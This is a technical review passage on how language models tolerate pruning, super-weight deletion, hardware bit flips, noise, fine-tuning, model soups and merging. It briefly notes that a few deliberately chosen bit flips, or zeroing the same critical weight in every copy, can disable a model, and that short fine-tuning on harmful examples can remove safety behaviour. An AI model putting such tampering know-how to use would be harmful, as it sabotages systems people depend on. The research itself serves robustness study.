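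The original model had a perplexity of 5.68 and an accuracy of 60.0%. Full retraining recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy in both cases.

Researchers studying "lottery tickets" look for small subnetworks that can learn as well as the full network. They usually train a network, delete some of its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values before training, and repeat. If the network was pretrained, they reset the weights to their pretrained values. The smaller network can learn the task well without the deleted weights.

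Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*, asked whether large pretrained networks need this computationally intensive search. They deleted the smallest weights in one step and fine-tuned the rest on each task. They define "essential sparsity" as the point beyond which deleting slightly more weights lowers performance by more than 1% compared with the full network. Up to that point, the set of weights they kept had a similarity above 98% to the set the lottery-ticket procedure kept.

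In one study, deleting 21.5% of the weights in BERT, an older language model, caused no loss on the tasks tested. The share of weights that could be deleted without loss varied with the difficulty of the task. Because the network was fine-tuned after deletion, these results show how well the surviving weights can learn a task, which is a more lenient test than running the pruned network without fine-tuning.

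How well a network tolerates pruning therefore depends on whether it is measured before or after retraining. The first measure is the loss immediately after deletion. The second is the lowest loss that further training of the remaining weights can reach, which depends on the data and the computing budget. With 8 layers removed, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.9% on GSM8K, but full retraining on that benchmark's training problems raised its score to as much as 51.5%.

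That was still far below the original 79.3%, so retraining has limits too. Shrestha and colleagues also tested a public version of Llama-3.1-8B that Nvidia had cut to half its layers and retrained on about 94 billion tokens. Even after further training on the original model's answers, it kept only 49% of its GSM8K score. Nvidia reported better results after more stages of training, so the remaining loss may not be permanent.

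### Are the deleted weights unused?

When Wanda deleted half of LLaMA-2-70B's weights, the model kept its accuracy, but its perplexity rose from 3.12 to 3.98. The deleted weights had therefore been improving its predictions, though not enough to change many answers on the accuracy tests. Harder tasks can depend on such small contributions. Qwen3-8B went from solving 19 AIME problems to solving 1 after SparseGPT deleted half its weights using web text as calibration data.

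Some weights are in use but replaceable. In the three-weight example, the first and second weights both contribute to the unit's output. If the first input is always half the second, adjusting either weight can make up for deleting the other, but deleting both would remove their whole contribution. This redundancy also explains why a method can delete many weights safely only if it chooses them together or adjusts the rest.

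Wanda's results are better evidence of real surplus, because Wanda leaves the surviving weights unchanged. Frantar and Alistarh also provide better evidence. They deleted half of OPT-175B's weights and rounded the rest to 4 bits with a negligible rise in perplexity, so the model could clearly tolerate more change after the deletion. But OPT-175B is an old model, and perplexity on ordinary text is a more lenient test than competition mathematics.

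Pruning could also produce varied copies of a template. The same rule with the same calibration text always deletes the same weights, so each copy would need different text or some randomness in which weights are deleted. Using different text can make the copies differ in ability. Changing only the calibration text moved Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 score by 30 percentage points at 50% sparsity, but by only 2.4 points at 30% sparsity.

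## Single weights and bit flips that disable a model

Deleting a single weight can ruin a large language model if that weight is a critical one, even though a good pruning method can delete half of the same model's weights with little loss of ability. Tests with random noise rarely reveal these weak points because the noise spreads its effect over billions of weights.

### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found such a weight in Llama-7B. They compared the effect of setting it to zero with the effect of deleting the 7,000 largest other weights:

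| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 largest other weights deleted | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| One super weight deleted | 35.1% | 1,211 |

Some of the 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight, so size does not explain its importance. Most of the tests were multiple-choice, but on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

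The super weight matters because it produces a very large number, called the "super activation". Each transformer layer contains a block that expands its list of numbers and then shrinks it again with a matrix called the down projection. In the third layer of Llama-7B, the super weight in this matrix multiplies an unusually large number from the expanded list and adds the result to one position in the model's internal state. Every later layer adds its output to its input, so the super activation stays at the same position and size through the rest of the network, whatever the prompt.

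Deleting the weight shrinks the super activation by 75%. The model then shifts probability from meaningful words to very common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9.0%.

Yu and colleagues also left the weight at zero but manually restored the super activation. This raised average accuracy to 50.1%, recovering only about two fifths of the loss, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

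Finding a super weight takes one run of the model on one prompt. Yu and colleagues record the inputs and outputs of every down projection and look for a layer where both contain an extreme spike. The positions of the two spikes identify the weight that connects them. The researchers delete that weight and repeat the search until the spikes have mostly gone. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and Phi-3-mini had the most, with six. In the chat versions they checked, the super weights were in the same places as in the base models.

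### Do all language models have them?

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletion on five models using coordinates they credit to Yu and colleagues. They measured perplexity and accuracy on ARC-Easy, school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
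|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

OLMo-7B kept almost three quarters of its accuracy advantage over guessing, even though its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold. In this test the model only has to assign the right option a lower perplexity than the others, without writing an answer. It can do that even if it gives all the options extremely low probabilities. Subramanian and colleagues deleted two of the four super weights in the original list for OLMo-7B, so deleting all four might lower its accuracy further.

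Subramanian and colleagues also deleted the two largest down-projection weights in each of five other models (three newer Llama models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B). Perplexity and accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that not all language models have super weights, but this experiment cannot establish that, because they chose the weights by size. Yu and colleagues had already shown that thousands of very large weights in Llama-7B are expendable. The five models may have super weights that only a search for activation spikes would find.

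There is less evidence on mixture-of-experts models, but it suggests that their vulnerability varies. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) searched four such models for activation spikes and found candidate super weights in all of them. Deleting the candidates stopped only Qwen3-MoE from writing coherent text. Its super weights were in three experts that, according to Wesel, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified as critical. That paper reports that a very small set of critical experts is common in open mixture-of-experts models. Wesel suggests that the other three models spread their work more evenly across experts, but did not test this explanation.

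The replication therefore confirms that some widely used models depend on a handful of weights. How common this is in newer models remains unknown.

### The worst direction

A change that disables a model can also be spread across many weights. Chen and colleagues searched for the most harmful direction in the three chat models they had tested with random noise. They repeatedly adjusted a perturbation to raise the loss, rescaling it each time to keep its length fixed. They then moved each model's weights along the resulting direction, using the same scale of lengths as for the random noise.

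Every measured ability was already at its worst at the smallest step tested. The curves for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety overlap completely.

Deleting a model's super weights can disable it while moving its weights only a short distance. The largest weights in OLMo-1B have a magnitude of about 0.83, so deleting its two super weights moves the model by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.2. Adding random noise with σ = 0.001 to all 1.28 billion weights would move it by about 36.

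A wide basin does give some protection in every direction, but very little. Chen and colleagues apply a known theorem about noisy functions to a model's weights. Suppose noisy copies of a template have an average score of p, on a scale from 0 to 1, and someone then shifts every copy by the same vector of length r. The new average is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, a shift of length 0.003 could lower the average to 0.61, and a shift of 0.009 could lower it to 0.04. For a 7-billion-weight model, the noise itself has a length of about 251. The guarantee therefore runs out at less than a twenty-thousandth of the distance that the model tolerates in a typical random direction.

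### Why the exponent bit matters most

Hardware can also alter single weights by accident. A stored bit may flip when cosmic radiation strikes a chip or when the chip's voltage is too low. Engineers call this a soft error because it corrupts data without damaging the chip.

The effect depends on which bit flips. A 16-bit floating-point number (float16) works like scientific notation in base two, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. For a weight of 0.02, single flips have these effects:

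| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.01999 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.028 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.01 |
| Sign bit | −0.02 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1,311 |

The highest exponent bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2, so flipping it always adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

Other formats have different worst cases. Bfloat16, a common alternative for language models, and the 32-bit format both have eight exponent bits, so flipping the highest one from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so flipping its highest bit moves the weight by only 128 steps, about the size of the largest weight the format can represent.

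Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found that models recovered best from bit flips in integers, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Bfloat16 probably does worse than float32 because it has half as many bits, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit the most damaging bit.

### Random flips in practice

Huang and colleagues tested three models with 4 to 9 billion weights on 13 tasks. They flipped one random bit per trial, in a stored weight or in a number the model was computing, and ran ten trials for each question. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most about 5 percentage points on any task. For flips in stored weights, the loss was at most 2 points on multiple-choice tasks and about 5 on programming.

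These small averages include a few large losses. Without faults, Phi-3.5-mini scored 84.0% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. It scored 62.8% when Huang and colleagues flipped the highest exponent bit of a computed number, and at least 80.5% when they flipped any other bit. If flipping the other 15 bits did no harm, the highest exponent bit would still lower the average over all bits by 1.3 points. The researchers measured the same loss for random flips at the same stage, so this bit may account for nearly all the damage.

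Two flips in the same weight did more harm than one. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 65.5% over the 13 tasks without faults, 64.0% with one flip and 61.9% with two. A mixture-of-experts version of the model lost less from flips in stored weights, because many of them fell in experts the model was not using. The router was an exception, since even one error there could send tokens to the wrong experts, but the router holds less than 0.1% of the weights.

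In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into individual instructions on a graphics chip as it ran six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights. In one case, a flip turned 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flipping the highest exponent bit changed the output without warning in up to about 24% of runs, while flipping low-order bits did so in less than 1%.

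Many other faults crashed the program, which makes them easy to notice. One fault crashed the program or changed its output in 21.7% of runs, and eight faults did so in 85.6%. That is close to the 85.9% expected if each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of disrupting a run, so additional faults seem to be dangerous mainly because each one is another chance of hitting something vital. Unlike these computation errors, a damaged weight would affect every later run until someone reloaded it.

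In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied lasting damage to the 8-bit integer weights of OPT-125M, a small Meta model. They made 500 copies and randomly flipped each bit with a probability of 0.0003, or about 200,000 flips per copy. Most copies stayed close to normal perplexity, but 26 (5.2%) exceeded 100, and the worst reached 6,442.

Liu and Chen then tested the flips in some of the ruined copies separately and found single flips that could ruin the model on their own. All the flips they traced affected weights that multiply the same input, which reached a value of about 6 while most of its neighbours stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same error in a weight therefore did about 30 times as much damage there. This is also why AWQ protects the weights with the largest inputs when it rounds a model. An attacker who chooses the bits deliberately can do far more harm with far fewer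 flips, and a few are enough to disable a model with billions of weights.

Damaged models can give wrong answers that still read fluently. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in the weights of models that solved competition mathematics or programming problems. They tried error rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ per bit, with ten trials each. At the lowest rates, most of the corrupted mathematics answers were fluent but contained faulty reasoning. As the rate rose, models began to mix languages or stop early, and finally produced meaningless tokens.

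Programming answers changed more abruptly. Above a flip rate of 10⁻⁹, all the corrupted answers were meaningless tokens. In a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, that rate flips about 112 bits, including about seven highest exponent bits. OPT-125M usually survived 200,000 flips, probably in large part because a flip cannot make its integer weights enormous.

Wen and colleagues give typical error rates of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for data-centre memory with error correction and 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ for memory on the processor chip. At 10⁻¹², a model of that size would have about a one-in-nine chance of containing a flipped bit.

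### What this means for making copies

Noise scaled to each weight should rarely damage a super weight badly. If the noise is typically 15% of each weight, a given weight loses at least half its value in only about one of every 2,300 draws. Noise with the same σ everywhere affects large weights even less. The critical weights that Subramanian and colleagues tracked in OLMo-1B averaged about 0.21 in size, so noise with σ = 0.003 would typically change them by about 1.5%.

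No study cited here directly tests how super weights respond to such noise. The closest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3. Some factors above 1 slightly improved accuracy, so these weights do not need to be exact.

Even moderate changes can harm a model if they affect only its largest weights. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 largest weights of OLMo-1B, its ARC-Easy accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.3%. In such runs, the trained weights changed by about 8% on average, and some changed by as much as 31%. By contrast, training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down projections raised accuracy to 64.2%. Subramanian and colleagues attribute the collapse to each large weight changing independently while the rest of its layer stayed fixed. Random noise also changes weights independently, though in directions not chosen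 by training, so a small percentage change is not necessarily safe.

Each altered copy therefore needs its own test. If someone made 1,000 copies by a method that ruins 5.2% of them, as the bit flips did to OPT-125M, about 52 would be useless, and testing ten at random would miss all of them 59% of the time. The test should also measure perplexity or written answers, because a badly damaged copy, such as OLMo-7B without its super weights, can still answer many multiple-choice questions correctly.

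People who make modified copies of a model can also leave its critical weights unchanged. Yu and colleagues did this for 4-bit rounding by limiting the size of extreme weights, rounding all the weights and then restoring the super weight to its original value. When large groups of weights shared a scale, this method reduced accuracy less than plain rounding did. Exempting a handful of weights among billions barely reduces the variety among copies.

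Leaving the super weight unchanged does not make every kind of change to the other weights safe. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) examined low-rank compression, which replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. Preserving the super weight was necessary but not sufficient to recover the layer's output, and a layer without a super weight was just as sensitive. Rotation protects more broadly against isolated errors. Liu and Chen used a version designed for this purpose and saw no collapses in their 1,000-trial tests of random bit flips.

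Exempted weights are identical in every copy, so someone able to tamper with stored weights could disable all the copies by changing the same weight in each. Reordering the hidden units differently in each copy would move that weight, but the attacker could still find it by searching for activation spikes.

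## Fine-tuned copies, edits and model soups

Fine-tuning is meant to change a network's behaviour, unlike most of the changes described so far, which are meant to preserve it. The new data determine the direction in which the weights move, so a network's tolerance for random noise is a poor guide to how far fine-tuning can move them before the network loses ability.

### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

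Chen and colleagues measured the distance between several pairs of models with about 7 billion weights. They compared these distances with a basin radius of 251, which is the length of random noise with σ = 0.003. The last column of the table gives the σ at which random noise would be as long as each distance.

| Change | Distance | Equivalent σ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, low learning rate | 0.25 | 0.000003 |
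| Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 0.00004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base version to chat version | 26 | 0.0003 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to its long-context version | 152 | 0.0018 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B to DeepSeek's reasoning model | 359 | 0.0043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 | 0.022 |

One training pass over Alpaca, a public set of instructions with model answers, moved the weights by about 1% of the radius. Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 0.000003 to 0.00001 made the distance almost 13 times as long.

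Chen and colleagues conclude that all common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, but their measurements include an exception. DeepSeek's reasoning model is a distance of 359 from its starting point, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for which they list the same radius of 251. The reasoning model is clearly undamaged, since it scored 93.6% on MATH-500 before Lucas and colleagues pruned it. Random noise of the same length would have cut Qwen2.5-7B's coding score from 0.88 to between 0.54 and 0.74.

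Qwen2.5-Math-7B's weights are much further from Qwen2.5-7B's. Chen and colleagues call the two distinct pretrained models, but Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, treat Qwen2.5-Math-7B as a specialist derived from the same base. It scored 84.4% on GSM8K in their tests. Noise of the same length as the difference between the two models' weights would have a σ more than three times the level at which Qwen2.5-7B's coding score reached zero.

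### Why a capable copy can lie outside the basin

The basin describes what happens when the weights move in random directions, but training does not move them at random. Chen and colleagues point out that so few directions improve a model that random noise is almost perpendicular to all of them. Fine-tuning follows these useful directions, so they argue that it should harm existing skills less than noise of the same length.

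Their measurements on a model with 127 million weights contradict this. Fine-tuning on a different collection of web text raised its loss on the original kind of text from 3.05 to 3.51, and fine-tuning on mathematics raised it to 3.39. Noise with σ = 0.005 raised it only to 3.07, although the noise typically changed each weight a hundred times as much as fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning improves a model's performance on the data used to train it, but it can damage skills those data do not exercise far more than noise does. For instance, a short run on harmful examples can remove a model's safety behaviour and leave its other skills intact.

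Whether old skills survive fine-tuning depends mainly on the fine-tuning data. Chen and colleagues moved the weights further along the direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its long-context version, which they chose because its training data resembled the original data. The model stayed safe about as far along this direction as it did under random noise. The safe range was narrower along the Alpaca direction, and its edge was steeper.

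Long training can also correct damage as it occurs, because each step adjusts the weights based on the model's current errors. The weights can therefore move far and end in a different region where the network works well, even if networks on the straight line between the start and end points work badly. Averaging the weights of the original and final networks tests for this, since the averaged network lies on that line.

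### Model soups

The usual practice is to fine-tune many copies of a model with different settings, keep the best and discard the rest. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) proposed averaging the fine-tuned copies instead, and gave two main recipes for doing so.

The uniform soup averages all the copies. The greedy soup is more selective:

1. Rank the copies by their accuracy on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training.
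2. Start the soup with the best copy.
3. Add the next copy to the average and measure the accuracy again.
4. Keep that copy if accuracy has not fallen, otherwise remove it, and go on to the next.

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, on ImageNet. They also tested the resulting models on five collections of less typical images, such as sketches. For comparison, they used an ensemble, which runs every copy and averages the outputs.

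| Network | ImageNet | Less typical images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single copy | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup (5 copies) | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The greedy soup came close to the ensemble's accuracy but takes no more compute to run than one copy. With ViT-G, a much larger image classifier, the greedy recipe selected 14 of 58 copies, and their average reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time. The copy that did best on the held-out data scored 90.72%. The gains on four text classification tasks were also small, from 0 to 1.4 points.

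The quadratic approximation explains why averaging can help. Suppose four copies surround the same minimum of the loss, each at a distance of 2 from it and in perpendicular directions. Their deviations partly cancel, so their average is only 1 away from the minimum. If the curvature is the same in all these directions, the average has a quarter of each copy's excess loss above the minimum. Consistent with this, Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging two copies helped more when their changes from the pretrained weights were closer to perpendicular.

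They also derived an approximation for the difference between a soup of two copies and an ensemble of the same copies. If the soup gives one copy a share α and the other 1 − α, then, leaving out a calibration factor,

loss of soup − loss of ensemble ≈ ½ α(1 − α)(V − C)

C is the curvature of the loss along the straight line between the two copies, measured at the soup. A loss that curves upwards along this line favours the soup. V measures how much the copies' outputs differ, weighted by the soup's uncertainty. V is never negative, so it always favours the ensemble, but it is small when the copies agree or the soup is confident.

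If there is a ridge between the copies, C is negative near the top of the ridge and the soup performs badly. Wortsman and colleagues saw such ridges mainly between copies fine-tuned with high learning rates. These copies were also less accurate, so the greedy recipe left them out.

Developers now use soups in released language models. According to Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, the OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights are averages of copies that finished their training on different data, and SmolLM3 is a weighted average, 90 to 10, of checkpoints from two stages of its training. These averages also degrade less than the models they combine when their weights are rounded.

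### The straight-line test

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced a test for whether two networks share a region. It measures the error of networks at points along the straight line between them:

barrier = highest error of αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ for α from 0 to 1, minus the average error of W₁ and W₂

Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. Frankle and colleagues checked 30 values of α and counted a barrier of less than two percentage points as close enough.

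They used the test to find out when training commits a network to one region. They trained each image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training the copies with the examples in different random orders. When they made the copies before any training, all but the smallest network failed the test, and networks with weights between those of the two copies did no better than random guessing.

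Copies that split a little later in training passed the test. ResNet-20, a small classifier, needed 3% of its training before the split, and ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, needed 20%. A later split also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on two of the smaller networks and gave every copy a full-length training run after the split. The results were practically the same, so the copies stayed connected because of their shared early training.

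Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model share all of its pretraining, which helps explain why averaging their weights into a model soup works. Shared pretraining doesn't guarantee that it will work, however, because the loss can be higher between copies fine-tuned at high learning rates than at the copies themselves.

### Averaging independently trained networks

Networks that start from different random weights usually fail the straight-line test, partly because their hidden units are in different orders. Consider a network with two inputs, x and y. Its first hidden unit receives x and has an outgoing weight of 1, and its second receives y and has an outgoing weight of −1, so the network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(y). A second network has the same two units in the opposite order and computes the same function. If we average the weights of the two networks, each hidden unit receives half of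 x plus half of y, and both outgoing weights are zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reorder the units of one network to match those of another before averaging the two networks' weights. They tried three ways to find the ordering. Activation matching runs both networks on the same data and pairs units with similar outputs. Weight matching pairs units with similar incoming and outgoing weights, one layer at a time, and repeats until the pairings stop changing. It needs no data and takes seconds. The third method trains the ordering to lower the loss of the averaged network. It was the slowest and gave the best results.

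Reordering units lowered the barrier to zero for wide versions of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, but not for narrow versions. On ImageNet, it reduced the barrier by 67%. The results support a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that most networks trained by SGD lie in a single region once their units are in matching order. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of good networks that no reordering can connect, so the conjecture describes the networks that training tends to produce rather than every good network.

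Reordering alone does little for large transformers, because they also have other symmetries, such as those in attention. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) used a wider set of symmetries to remove the barrier between small image transformers. Li and Shen extended the approach to larger models in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026). They transform each network without changing its function, and train the transformations to lower the loss along the line between the two networks. The table shows the loss barrier for independently trained pairs. Pythia is a family of open language models, and ViT-Large is an image classifier.

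| Pair | Not aligned | Aligned by weight matching | Both networks aligned by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |

A barrier of 4.60 means the worst network on the line has about 100 times the perplexity of its parents, and a barrier of 0.23 means about 26% more. The barrier stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, so size is not the only factor. Li and Shen suggest training data, starting weights and the course of training also matter. A 26% rise in perplexity could still come with a serious loss of skill on harder tasks, as the pruning results showed.

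Alignment is usually unnecessary for fine-tuned copies of one template, because they keep the template's order of units. It becomes necessary if each copy's units are shuffled as a defence against tampering.

### Merging specialists

Soups combine copies fine-tuned for the same task. Engineers also merge copies fine-tuned for different tasks, such as mathematics and code, in the hope of getting both skills in one network. The basic tool is the task vector, which is the fine-tuned copy's weights minus the original model's. Task arithmetic adds the copies' task vectors together, multiplies the sum by a chosen factor and adds the result to the original model's weights. Subtracting a task vector instead can make a model worse at that task.

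Specialists often change the same weight in opposite directions, so part of each change cancels when they are merged. To limit this, a method called TIES first resets all but the largest changes in each specialist to zero. For each weight, it then checks whether the remaining changes are mostly increases or mostly decreases, and discards those in the other direction. If three specialists change a weight by 0.03, 0.01 and −0.02, TIES drops the −0.02 and merges the other two.

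DARE relies on the finding that most of a fine-tuning change can be dropped at random. It deletes a random fraction p of the changes and divides the rest by 1 − p, so the average change stays the same. With p = 0.9, a change of 0.001 becomes zero nine times out of ten and 0.01 otherwise. This is the same as adding noise whose length is √(p/(1 − p)) times that of the original change, or three times for p = 0.9.

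That arithmetic may explain why DARE works after light fine-tuning. The Alpaca run with the higher learning rate moved Qwen2.5-7B by 3.14, so dropping 90% of the change adds noise of length 9.4, far below what the model tolerates. For a specialist at a distance of 1,821, the noise would be about 5,460 long, more than ten times the length that reduced the coding score to zero.

Lee and colleagues tested such a merge. They combined Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics and coding specialists, applying half of the average change, and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks:

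| Network | Six-benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Template | 68.0% |
| Mathematics specialist | 61.5% |
| Coding specialist | 64.8% |
| Task arithmetic | 49.5% |
| TIES | 61.1% |
| DARE, 90% dropped | 30.0% |
| PRISM | 67.8% |

PRISM, the paper's own method, averages the task vectors, sets all but the largest changes to zero, then shrinks those. The merged model avoids collapse mainly because it stays close to the template, since PRISM's change is only 2.2% as long as the plain average. Scaling the plain average down to that length produced a model that scored 68.1%. PRISM scored slightly higher than the template in coding, with 65.9% against 62.8% on HumanEval. But it scored 30.2% on MATH-500, compared with 53.6% for the mathematics specialist, so the merge did not carry over most of that specialist's skill.

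### Predicting which merges fail

Across 22 merges from four model families, Lee and colleagues found no intermediate outcomes. Fifteen merges stayed within a point of the template or beat it, and seven collapsed. To predict a collapse before merging, they calculate

score = c√(I/K)

where K is the number of specialists, c is the factor applied to the average change, and I is the variance of the specialists' changes to each weight, averaged over the weights. If two specialists change a typical weight by 0.012 and −0.004, both changes are 0.008 from their average. With c = 0.5, the score is 0.5 × 0.008/√2, or about 0.0028.

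A threshold of 0.0019 caught five of the seven collapses and raised no false alarms. Lee and colleagues then fixed the threshold, predicted the outcomes of 14 merges before testing them, and got 12 right. The exact threshold is not well determined, because no merge scored between 0.0007 and 0.0041.

The score estimates a random disturbance per weight, so it is on the same scale as σ. The merge of the mathematics and coding specialists scored 0.00425, and random noise of about that size began to destroy Qwen2.5-7B's coding ability. The match is suggestive but rough, because the merges changed only part of each layer and the benchmarks differed.

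In one of the collapses that the score missed, Lee and colleagues merged Qwen2.5-7B's coding specialist with the chat version of the same specialist. The two had changed in nearly the same way, so the variance was tiny and the score was only 0.00019. But the merge applied half of their shared change, which put the altered weights about halfway between the template and the coding specialist. The merged model's average accuracy was 39.3%, compared with 68.1% for the template and 64.8% for the coding specialist. This is good evidence that extended training had moved the specialist into a different region of weight space, although it is not an exact straight-line test because the weights outside the altered blocks stayed at the template's values.

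Some of the harmless merges are weaker evidence of tolerance than they appear. Lee and colleagues first shrink every task vector to the length of the shortest. Adding the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B to the mathematics and coding specialists raised the score to 68.6%, but the chat version is at a distance of only 26 from the template, so the shrinking probably reduced the mathematics specialist's change to about 1% of its original length.

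The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work that found collapses with every merging method tried and traced them more to conflicts between the specialists' internal representations than to conflicting changes in their weights. Lee and colleagues' results agree in one respect, because the share of weights on which specialists disagreed in sign did not help predict collapse, although the size of the disagreement did. According to the survey, many reported gains from merging shrink when a task requires several of the merged skills at once.

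Merging ordinary public models is safer but improves performance little. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They merged random selections of 2 to 12 versions of the same model and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Only task arithmetic, of the six merging methods, reliably beat both the original model and every individual version, and its average gain was generally under 1%. TIES stayed close to the original model, partly because the setting they chose applied only a tenth of the merged change.

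Merging works better when the specialists are first adapted to interfere less with each other. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) did this with five specialists. On a scale where 100 is the specialists' own performance, the best merged models averaged 102.9 for Llama-3.1-8B and 104.6 for Gemma-2-9B. Interference can therefore still be reduced after the template is chosen.

### How far copies can drift apart

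Lee and colleagues also tracked the merge score while training one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese web pages and another on biomedical abstracts. The score grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training text, as a random walk's distance from its starting point grows with the number of steps. After training on a billion tokens each, the copies could still be merged without harm. If that trend continued, the score would cross the threshold after about 7.5 billion tokens.

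Raising the learning rate fivefold took the pair well past the threshold within another billion tokens. Both copies kept improving on their own kind of text, with the Japanese copy's perplexity falling from 16.7 to 12.2, but their merge scored 35.8%, compared with 56.1% for the template.

Direct edits to a model's knowledge also accumulate. An engineer can change a single fact by calculating a small adjustment to one or a few weight matrices. If the edits are equal in length, 100 of them move the weights 10 times as far as one edit when their directions are unrelated, and 100 times as far when they all point the same way.

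Suppose each edit has a length of 1 and changes the same matrix of 70 million weights. Noise with σ = 0.003 in that matrix has a length of about 25, which would take 625 unrelated edits to match, but only 25 edits in the same direction. An edit follows a chosen direction and may do far more damage than noise, so these figures don't estimate how many edits a model can take. But because edits in the same direction add up faster, repeated editing can ruin a model that tolerates each edit on its own, and a good method has to keep the edits from reinforcing one another.

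Copies fine-tuned briefly at a low learning rate usually share a region, while long training or a high learning rate can separate them. There is no single distance at which this happens. Someone making varied copies can check whether two share a region by averaging them and testing the result, but a poor result does not mean that either copy is faulty. The check is uninformative for copies made with independent random noise, because averaging cancels part of the noise and brings the result closer to the template.

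## What makes a trained network more or less tolerant

Two networks of the same size and design can differ greatly in how much change they tolerate, depending on their training. The learning rate and the training algorithm matter, but researchers disagree about whether the amount of training data does.

### Longer training

A language model's predictions usually keep improving with more training text, but Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that the model also becomes more fragile. They trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, then added Gaussian noise to the trained weights. They scaled the noise to the spread of the weights' random initial values, so its size did not depend on how long training lasted.

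The same noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer. At first, the models improved faster than their sensitivity grew, so longer training still made them better even after noise was added. Past a certain point, longer training made the noisy models worse, and that point came earlier when the noise was stronger. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern.

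Springer and colleagues explain the turning point with a simple network, two n × n matrices multiplied together and trained to match a third. The network learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength s removes s² from the error, but the weights that store it also amplify noise, adding about 2nσ²s to the error of a noisy copy.

With n = 100 and σ = 0.1, learning a pattern of strength s adds 2s to a noisy copy's error. A pattern of strength 5 removes 25 from the error and adds 10, so it is worth learning. A pattern of strength 1 removes 1 and adds 2, so the noisy copy would do better without it. The weak patterns that a network learns late in training help only if its weights stay almost undisturbed.

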